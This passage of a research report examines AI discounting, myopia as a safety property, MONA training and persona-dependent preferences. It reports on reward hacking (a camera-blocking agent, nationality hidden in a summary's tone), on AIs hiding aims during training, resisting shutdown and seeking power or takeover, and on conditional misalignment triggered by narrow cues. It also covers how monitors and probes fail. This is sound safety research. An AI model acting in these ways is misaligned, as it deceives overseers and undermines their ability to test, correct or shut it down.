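A hyperbolic discount curve measured on one day doesn't establish that an agent will change its mind. An agent could give hyperbolic answers on day 0, permanently keep the weight it gave each date that day, and still carry out all its plans. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes static preference reversals, which appear when people compare different delays on the same day, from dynamic ones, which appear as time passes. Discount curves for language models are mainly evidence about static reversals.

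*EconEvals* (2025) reports some of the most orderly results. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For each model, it found the annual interest rate that best fitted the choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also scored how closely each model's choices matched those of an agent that applied that rate perfectly. All but one of the models scored at least 0.80 out of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.98, and newer models tended to score higher. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models tested applied it with average accuracies between 94% and 100%.

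A single rate that fits several delays suggests exponential discounting. But *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's discount curve, and that hyperbolic fits improved with model size while exponential fits got worse. The two findings may be compatible, because the curves hardly differ at low rates. At 5% a year, a reward five years away has a weight of 0.78 under exponential discounting and 0.80 under hyperbolic.

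The *EconEvals* rates also resemble ordinary interest rates, so the models may be working out what the money could earn. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that any agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its other preferences. A model's choices about money may therefore reveal little about how it would trade off finishing a task against obeying an order.

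Other studies found less orderly behaviour:

- Tak and colleagues tested models with sums of roughly $25 to $85. Most of the models, including several that reasoned first, didn't show the expected pattern of becoming more willing to wait as the extra payment grew and the delay shrank.
- *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using weights of 1 for today and βδᵗ for later dates. A β below 1 means a bias towards the present. The models were generally at the patient end, but four had a δ above 1, as if they preferred to receive the same money later. Gemini's median β was 1.13, which implies a bias towards the future.
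- Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. A small Qwen 3 model chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

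Rios-Sialer and colleagues also estimated a hyperbolic k below 0.005 for the language models they tested, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is a daily rate, as is usual for the questionnaire they used, both values are far too low to cause the reversal in the shutdown example. An AI with k = 0.005 would resist on day 10 only if the payoff from complying came more than 133 days later, instead of two. For a person with k = 0.013, the delay would have to be more than 51 days. Reversals could still happen over shorter periods if the two payoffs were closer in size.

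Models may also be imitating human behavior described in their training data. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but did not prefer 16 cents in one week to the same 20 cents. Its explanation was that this is a common pattern that often reflects hyperbolic discounting.

Stated preferences may not predict behaviour either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to standard tests of preferences, such as how much they care about others' payoffs, with their behaviour in games about shared resources. The answers didn't consistently predict the behaviour, although a description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in others.

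Abels and colleagues also distinguish discounting from limited planning. An AI that gives the future no weight chooses the same actions as one that looks only one step ahead, so either could resist shutdown for a small immediate gain. The remedies would differ, because showing an AI the later consequences of resisting might change its choice if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it gives the future no weight.

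## Does short-sightedness keep an AI safe if its discounting is hyperbolic or unstable?

An AI that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to deceive people or gather power for later use. The protection is weaker if the AI discounts hyperbolically, because it can seem short-sighted in a short test and still care about the distant future. The protection may also fade over time if the AI only seems short-sighted because it forecasts badly. Training an AI on short-term rewards alone prevented some kinds of cheating in small experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's own motives are short-term.

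### Why full myopia requires time inconsistency

An AI that hides its aims during training usually has to do what its developers want, and it benefits only once they trust it. Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, describe this as sacrificing reward now for reward later, which a fully myopic agent would never do. But myopia doesn't make an agent competent. In one of their examples, an AI that tries to imitate people sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people want paperclips, and turns the universe into them.

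The AI researcher Abram Demski has proposed a more exact definition of myopia. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that an agent gives to the ith reward when it makes its nth decision. For a fully myopic agent,

fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise

Demski calls an objective myopic if these weights cannot be written as a function of i alone, which means that how much a given reward matters depends on which decision the agent is making. For example, a fully myopic agent gives Tuesday's reward no weight when it decides on Monday and all the weight when it decides on Tuesday.

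Exponential weights, γ^(i − n), also depend on n, but multiplying all of the nth decision's weights by γⁿ removes n and leaves γⁱ. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency allows this rescaling. A myopic objective in Demski's sense is therefore time-inconsistent.

A fully myopic agent, which gives no weight to future rewards, cannot be time-consistent. If the agent will value a reward on Tuesday, time consistency requires it to give that reward some weight on Monday. The weight can be tiny, as with exponential discounting at γ = 0.01, but a large enough reward on Tuesday would still justify a sacrifice on Monday. A safety method that depends on zero weight therefore requires a time-inconsistent AI.

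### A button that tests for myopia

Xu and Hubinger propose a test in which an agent can press a button in each episode, a stretch of activity that developers score as a unit. Pressing gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. Not pressing stands in for deception, because in both cases the agent gives up reward now for more later. If the agent values reward in the next episode at w times reward now, it presses only when w is below 0.1.

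A fully myopic agent presses every time, so after a hundred presses it has gained 100 and lost 1,000, counting the last penalty. This resembles a money pump, and designers who rely on myopia want the agent to keep pressing. The section on more capable systems considers whether an AI would rewrite itself to stop.

An agent that gives later episodes no weight can still refrain if it believes that its earlier self reasoned exactly as it does now. If it refrains, its earlier self probably refrained too, and it scores 0. If it presses, its earlier self probably pressed too, and it scores 1 − 10 = −9. It therefore refrains. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality, and it lets an agent that makes only short-sighted decisions behave like a patient one.

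Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. In another version of the test, each press takes 10 from every agent that exists after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to having already passed that step expects to gain 1 and lose 10p by pressing, so it refrains if p is more than 10%. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or already in use might similarly behave deceptively for a benefit it could be about to receive.

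The agent's goal matters as well as its horizon. An agent could have the myopic goal of not pressing the button, and Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. They think training is unlikely to produce such contrived goals. A more natural danger is an AI that wants its overseer's approval right now, which would give it a reason to tamper with the overseer's brain chemistry.

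They suggest giving the AI a "dumb decision theory", under which it would never cooperate with copies of itself, doubt which step it was at, or rewrite itself to reason differently. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by their effects, already blocks the bargain with an earlier self, because pressing now can't affect what happened before. But an agent that used causal decision theory could do better by rewriting itself, so the theory fails the last requirement.

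A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* replied that today's reinforcement learning reinforces each action separately, so it does discourage reward-seeking AIs from cooperating with their copies if the training tasks include chances to do so. Training that selected among whole policies might encourage cooperation instead. That reader still worried about AIs that are unsure where they are. Another reader doubted that developers could instil such a specific belief about an AI's own origins, and was uneasy about a plan that keeps AIs foolish in some ways while they surpass people in others.

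### The long tail of hyperbolic discounting

Suppose two AIs both give the next step half the weight of the current one. One discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5, and the other hyperbolically with k = 1. The comparison in this table and the calculations after it are original to this report.

| Steps ahead | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
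| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8 in 10³¹ | 1 in 101 |

A test using rewards one step away can't distinguish the hyperbolic AI from the exponential one. With rewards two steps away, it has to distinguish a weight of 0.33 from one of 0.25, which takes many answers if the AI's choices are noisy. But at a hundred steps, the hyperbolic AI would give up 1 now for any gain above 101, while the exponential AI would need a gain of more than 10³⁰.

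Neither of these AIs would press the button, so the test would reject both. A more short-sighted pair, with γ = 0.05 and k = 19, would pass, because both AIs give the next episode a weight of 0.05 and therefore press. Suppose instead that pressing causes a loss of 10,000 after a hundred episodes, rather than 10 after one. The exponential AI still presses, but the hyperbolic AI values the loss at 10,000/1,901, or about 5.3, so it doesn't press.

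The weights on distant rewards matter most for power, because power can raise every later reward. For the AI with γ = 0.5, the weights on all future steps add up to 1, so a permanent gain of 1 per step is worth at most 1 to it now. For the AI with k = 1, the same gain is worth 4.2 over a hundred steps and 13.4 over a million, and the total keeps growing without limit as more steps are counted.

Preference reversals limit the danger somewhat. Suppose that under some scheme the AI would lose 1 unit of utility at step 50 and gain 10 at step 80. An AI with k = 19 favours the scheme at the start, when it weights the loss by 1/951 and the gain by 1/1,521, but would refuse at step 50, when the weights are 1 and 1/571. This reversal protects people unless the AI can set the scheme to run automatically. It would give up only about 0.006 units at the start to do that, so the danger comes mainly from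 schemes it can automate at almost no loss to itself.

If an option requires giving up nothing now, any positive weight on the future, even 8 in 10³¹, is enough to break a tie between gathering power and not gathering it. A fully myopic AI would be indifferent and might do either.

*Utility Engineering* fitted hyperbolic discount curves to language models' choices about money. This gives some reason to take hyperbolic discounting in AI seriously, but it doesn't show how the models would value power.

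### Impatience that comes from poor forecasts

An AI might seem to discount the future when it is really just bad at predicting it. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study agents that value all dates equally but find distant events harder to predict. Suppose that events of some type have values that average zero, with variance V, and that the error in a forecast t steps ahead has variance E × t. A sensible forecaster relies less on noisier forecasts, so it multiplies each forecast by

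V / (V + E × t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α = E/V. This is exactly hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. If α is 1, an event that is really worth 10 looks worth 5, on average, when it is one step away and about 0.1 when it is a hundred steps away.

Impatience caused by poor forecasts would look like exponential discounting only if the variance of the forecasting error grew exponentially with the delay. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions this requires heroic. Such impatience is therefore likely to have the long tail that a short test misses.

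This short-sightedness is also likely to shrink as forecasts improve. The model predicts that agents will seem more patient when they are more intelligent, have more experience of the task or have more time to think. Studies of people broadly support this. People with higher IQ scores tend to discount less, and participants who had to wait an hour before dividing up a task chose more patiently. Monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little when the same choice resembled foraging.

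The model is about people, so applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose an AI must predict the cost of pressing the button, and α = 19. On average it acts as if the next episode had a weight of 0.05, so it presses the button. If it averages three independent forecasts instead of relying on one, α falls to 6.3 and the weight rises to 0.14. It then doesn't press the button, although its values haven't changed. An upgrade that improved its forecasts could have the same effect, so developers would need to repeat their tests after each one.

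Developers could test for this kind of impatience by telling the AI plainly what each option will lead to. If it then becomes patient, poor forecasting was probably the cause. They could also offer the AI a way to restrict its later choices. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent would give something up for this, but Gabaix and Laibson's agents never would, because they expect their later decisions to rest on better information.

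Poor forecasts can even make the distant future look better than it is. As a forecast gets noisier, it moves towards the average for events of that type. If extra computing power is usually worth 1 to an AI, a particular gain that is really worth 0.5 will look better the further away it is, because forecasts get noisier with distance.

### MONA: training on approval instead of outcomes

Developers can also make the training process short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved rewards later.

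Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise the reward for its current action plus the discounted rewards that follow. If an early action makes later rewards easier to get, training reinforces it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this link. In situation s, it trains the AI to choose the action a that maximises

R(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

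Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, giving it the same feedback as ordinary training:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests so simple that bad code passed | Scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's tone | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
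| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The AI made its decision without seeing the original application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the summary still conveyed nationality indirectly. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more negatively.

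The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the AI for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the original model already tended to leave nationality out.

All three tasks were small. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each, and the coding model started with instructions to program badly, to leave room for improvement. The camera task took place on a simple grid, where cheating became more likely as the researchers trained the agent to look further ahead. When approval was less accurate, however, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all.

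MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In one experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The AI learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned.

Training can also count only the rewards within a fixed number of steps, an approach that Farquhar and colleagues contrast with discounting. A discount function gradually reduces the influence of later rewards, whereas a cut-off removes them from the objective. A cut-off would avoid the hyperbolic tail, but later rewards can still have some indirect influence. If the cut-off is two steps ahead, today's action depends on what the AI will do tomorrow, and training shapes tomorrow's action using rewards from the day after.

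MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the coding task, the AI could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It also has a reason to mislead whoever approves its current action. An AI trained with MONA also can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a winning move that looked like a blunder to experts, and MONA would probably never have taught it that move. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

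### Why myopic training doesn't settle motives

MONA removes one incentive to cheat over several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the AI won't cheat this way. They point out that language models learn by predicting one piece of text at a time, yet can write coherent paragraphs. An AI might also cheat because of a character it acquired in another part of its training.

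Demski's *Partial Agency* explains why much ordinary training favours short-sighted strategies. Suppose a predictive model could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Training would penalise whatever caused the first answer and reinforce whatever produced the second, so the worse first answer would get little or no credit for the later success. Reinforcement learning can favour such trade-offs because it is designed to pass credit back to earlier steps.

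This argument concerns the behaviour that training rewards. Demski adds that a system with goals of its own could give myopic answers during training while having less myopic values. Similarly, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says the strongest reason to worry that reward-seeking makes AIs harder to correct is that AIs may please their overseers now to accomplish something later.

Developers can measure how much an AI cares about its score, but this doesn't show why it cares. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, which scores its work, rewards one coding style and that its developers prefer a second. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the other copy does, the model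 is following the grader rather than the developers.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Sensitivity to the grader tended to grow during training, while sensitivity to other authorities stayed fairly flat. But a model that wants a high score for its own sake would pass this test, and so would one that wants a high score to avoid modification. Only the first motive is myopic, so the result doesn't show that training produced a myopic motive.

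Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a test that might separate the two. Developers would offer the AI full control of its own reward in an isolated computer and tell it truthfully that this is a test. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if its developers then decide not to release it, while an AI with longer-term aims would decline. This is a practical version of the button, offering immediate reward followed by a later loss.

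The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If it suspects that its developers will interrupt it and train against what it did, it may decline for purely short-term reasons. Training on the results could also teach it to distrust such offers, which would make later tests useless.

### Plans that depend on short-term motives

Some recent proposals assume that an AI cares only about the current episode. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such an AI would make a good monitor of its own copies, because it would gain nothing in the current episode by hiding a copy's misbehaviour and would risk a low reward if developers found out.

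How safe a short-sighted AI is depends on what it counts as an episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can cover several conversations. An AI that receives its reward after a small programming job has little chance to take over anything first, but one that treats its whole period of use as a single episode might find that taking over is the best way to get a high reward.

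Developers could try to make motives narrower still, so that an AI takes each action only to get that action reinforced, since taking over with a single action would be nearly impossible. Redwood Research suggests that MONA would favour such motives, because it lets developers score actions within an episode separately. Once an AI had these motives, developers could remove the separate approval scores and reward all its actions for the final result, so it would work towards that result as well as any other AI.

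A short-sighted agent might still cooperate with itself across several actions. If one action gave it control of the reward system, it could reward the other actions while giving up almost no reward for that one, so even slight concern for the other actions' rewards might be enough. This is a version of the problem in which a short-sighted agent cooperates with its earlier self.

An AI that is mostly short-sighted but cares slightly about gaining power could still undermine its developers when this would lose it little immediate reward. Redwood Research also expects small long-term goals to become more influential if the AI reflects on its values, because such goals give it a reason to preserve them, while goals such as maximising current reward mostly don't.

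Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes a way to get useful work from short-sighted AIs. Suppose an AI cares only about rewards that arrive within a month. If people ask it in August about a November election, it may write something that sounds impressive, because nobody can check the prediction in time to reward it. The proposal divides the forecast into shorter ones:

1. In August, the AI predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast.
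2. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and developers reward the August answer for matching this prediction.
3. In October, it predicts the winner, and developers reward the September answer for matching.
4. In November, developers reward the October answer for matching the result.

The October forecaster has a reason to be accurate, so the September forecaster does best by predicting an accurate answer, and so does the August one. Biases can build up along the chain. Suppose each forecaster loses the square of its expected error but gains b × p from predicting a probability p, because it prefers optimistic forecasts. It then adds b/2 to the prediction it would otherwise make. With b = 0.04, three forecasters would raise a 50% forecast to 56%. Training can correct this, because every biased forecast misses its target.

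The AI also has to believe that developers will check its answers and still control its rewards. If it expected misaligned AIs to seize control of the rewards, it might make whatever takeover forecasts those AIs would reward. A forecast can also cause the outcome it describes, even if the AI has no long-term scheme. Arun imagines several AI companies asking the AI whether their competitors will stay cautious. The AI predicts that they will race, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true.

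The method also requires the AI to care about a reward one month away, because otherwise the checks won't motivate it. Ideally, it wouldn't care at all about rewards after that. A hyperbolic AI that gave next month's reward a weight of 0.5 would give the following month's a weight of 0.33, so it would have a reason to sacrifice some accuracy now if that made its later forecasts easier. Arun also notes that AIs later in the chain might be less short-sighted because they had more training on long tasks, so the result of testing the August forecaster may not hold for the October one.

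## What breaks when an AI has different preferences in different personas?

A language model can play many characters, and one character's preferences can conflict with another's even if each character's preferences are consistent. A safety method fitted to the default character may then fail when the model plays a different one. In experiments, changing the persona changed a model's preferences across many kinds of task, and some training left misbehaviour that appeared mainly in particular contexts. Keeping a model in one stable character reduces the problem, provided that character is safe.

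### How one model plays several characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a language model acquires personas. Developers first train the model to predict text, including novels, speeches and forum arguments. In one story, Linda might ask David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, the model has to predict what someone with David's aims would do. It therefore learns to imitate many personas, each with its own pattern of answers and preferences. Later training refines one of them, a helpful Assistant, which becomes the default.

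Suppose an AI manages a company's backups and has two personas. The cautious one prefers storage provider X to provider Y, and the thrifty one prefers Y to X. Either would pay a $10 fee to move the files to the provider it prefers. The files start with Y:

1. A question about security brings out the cautious persona, which pays $10 to move the files to X.
2. A question about the budget brings out the thrifty persona, which pays $10 to move them back to Y.
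3. Another question about security starts the cycle again.

After 100 changes of persona, the company has lost $1,000 and its files are back where they started. Each persona can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the whole system has no single utility function, because that function would have to score X both above and below Y. Designers could add the context as a second input, u(option, context), but this kind of redescription can make any behaviour look coherent, and the company would still lose the money.

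Time-inconsistent agents can lose money in a similar way. Their preferences change on a predictable schedule set by their discount function, whereas an AI's persona can change in response to the latest message. Anyone who can write to the AI may therefore be able to time the changes.

A change of persona also differs from a framing effect. In the disease problem, only the wording of the options changed, and the students presumably wanted to save lives under both descriptions. When the persona changes, the AI's aims change, so its answers to many questions should shift together, even if the wording stays the same.

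### Seven personas choose between the same tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured how preferences shift between personas in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They offered the model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, let it choose which to do, and fitted a utility score to each task. They did this for the default Assistant and for six personas described in the prompt: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a cruel man and an AI that believes it has experiences.

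Different personas' scores had little in common. The highest correlation between any two was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist. The cruel persona's scores correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so it tended slightly to like what the Assistant disliked.

For comparison, Gilg and colleagues also measured Gemma's preferences on 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The scores had a correlation of 0.975 with those measured without a prompt, so adding this prompt apparently did not change the persona.

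The low correlations partly reflect how the researchers chose the personas. They tried 15 descriptions and kept a set with clearly different preferences. The descriptions also spelled out what each character liked. The experiment therefore shows how far a model's preferences can move, but it doesn't measure how far they usually move. Fitting a utility function to a persona also doesn't show that its choices are free of cycles.

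Gilg and colleagues found a pattern similar to Gemma's in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had a character trained into them and so didn't need a description of it. The preferences of a version trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice had a correlation of −0.14 with those of the original model. These findings count against another objection a sceptic could raise, that Gemma has one constant aim, to follow instructions, and that only the instructions changed.

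A description doesn't fully determine a persona's preferences, though. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 descriptions of what to care about and had them play strategic games. The descriptions changed the models' broad priorities as intended, but the exact weights the models gave to different concerns varied with the model and the game.

### How a model drifts out of its default persona

A model can also leave its default persona without anyone asking it to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. They then subtracted the average activations for the other characters from the average for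 the default Assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how much its current persona resembles the Assistant.

Next, other AI models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, which suggests that the persona depends heavily on what the user has just written.

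Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted from that persona until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

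Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts how dangerous a persona is. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to connect positions in this space to a persona's preferences.

### Training that changes only some contexts

Developers can also change a persona by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models in that study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Most of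 the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on that behaviour makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. If the customer asked for insecure code to teach a class, writing it is weak evidence about the writer's character.

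The broad change could instead be a by-product of how training adjusts the network, with no inference about character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful data from four unrelated domains shared a small set of internal directions, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. This supports the view that fine-tuning draws on a character the model could already play. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a similar finding by another team, of a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls broad misalignment.

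The misalignment can also appear only with certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if some bad data slipped into a developer's training set. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture and asked the eight questions twice, once normally and once with a prompt to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

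| Insecure code in training | Question format | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Normal | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Normal | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 90% | Python | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic, such as fish. In another experiment, one-fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

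Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models have learned "conditional personas", which seemingly trivial details in the prompt can trigger. The breadth of the misbehaviour is evidence for personas over the simpler possibility that the models learned a rule for one kind of context. A rule about recipes wouldn't explain bad answers about how to make money in the maritime industry.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then fine-tuned it again on 10,000 helpful conversations. The second round cut misaligned answers to almost none in the normal format and 0.41% in the Python format.

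Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user requested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. They nearly always claimed to be Hitler when the prompt was included, and even a prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought out the persona at substantial rates. When the researchers repeated the training with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought out the persona.

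### When changed beliefs look like a changed persona

An AI can behave differently in two contexts even if its preferences are the same in both. For example, an AI that always wants a high score will behave honestly when it believes its grader rewards honesty, and dishonestly when it believes the grader rewards results.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, found evidence of this when they extended their experiments on o3 from coding style to honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

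The AI's belief about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept its promise in the version from late in reinforcement learning, but made little difference in an early version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the AI faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

These copies may be coherent, since changing an agent's beliefs can change its best action without changing its utility function. A real change of persona would alter the AI's choices even if its beliefs about the grader stayed fixed. The difference affects which remedy works, because keeping the AI in one persona wouldn't help if that persona's honesty depended on who was grading. The danger for someone relying on a safety test is much the same, because the AI could pass the test while it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, then break its promises later.

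### What each safety method loses

Safety tests are the easiest case to quantify. Suppose an AI obeys 99% of shutdown orders in its default persona, but only 60% in a persona that appears in 5% of conversations. Its true failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

A test that sampled only the default persona would measure a failure rate of 1%. But about two-thirds of the failures come from the rare persona, and an attacker who could bring out that persona at will could get the AI to fail 40% of the time.

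Testing on a random sample of real conversations would give the right average if the sample were large enough. But if a persona appeared once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers therefore need to look for unusual personas deliberately and report a separate result for each. Finding these personas may require looking inside the model, because *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) concludes that prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviours a model hides or resists.

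Asking the AI about its character is unreliable too. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The three versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The three trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when these three answered each of 350 test questions ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65% (insecure code), 97% (security advice) and 92% (legal advice) of the questions.

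The last three versions also give reason not to assume that every persona is coherent. The version trained on insecure code picked out 97% of its own harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. How it described itself and how it behaved didn't fit one consistent character.

Monitors that read a model's activations can fail for a similar reason. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to predict how strongly it prefers a task, on only the Assistant's choices. In Gemma, the probe partly adapted to the active persona. Its predictions for the cruel persona had a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's own scores, even though those scores were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's. But when they trained a sadistic character into a larger Qwen model, the correlation was −0.10, so a probe trained on that model's Assistant could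 not predict the sadist's preferences. A lie detector trained on the Assistant might likewise miss lies told by another persona.

Developers mostly use reward models to train the Assistant's answers, so even a reward model that captures exactly what people want may not give the AI's other personas the same preferences. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the effects of training can spread far beyond its subject or appear only in response to narrow cues, so developers can't assume that only the good effects will spread.

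Under utility indifference, compensation that suits the default persona would be too small for a persona that cared more about continuing to operate, and too large for one that cared less. Designers could calculate separate compensation for each persona, but they would always have to know which one was active.

A shutdown commitment made by one persona need not bind another, which may treat the promise as just a line from earlier in the conversation. Gilg and colleagues' slacker persona might be willing to shut down anyway, but their strategist persona, whose prompt tells it to judge every task by whether it brings power, might not. These are guesses, because the experiment tested choices between tasks, not shutdown. If the default persona foresaw the change, it could try to bind its successor in advance, as a sophisticated time-inconsistent agent might.

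Short-sightedness may not carry over from one persona to another either, since fiction is full of AIs with long-term plans. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example of a dangerous AI goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model more likely learned it from stories about AI, so developers can't rule out long-term aims just by checking which behaviour their training rewards.

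### Keeping the AI in one character

All of these failures require the AI to leave its default persona or to have a different one in some contexts, so keeping the default character stable is itself a safety method. If the rare persona in the shutdown example appeared in 1% of conversations instead of 5%, the failure rate would fall from 2.95% to 1.39%, even if that persona were as disobedient as before.

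Lu and colleagues tested a way to do this called activation capping. While the model is writing, it adjusts the activations h in some of the network's layers according to

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model's position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula raises the position to 5. A position already above 5 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ near the Assistant's typical position.

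They tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when asked the same questions without a character. Capping cut harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. It also prevented the harmful replies in the simulated conversations with distressed users.

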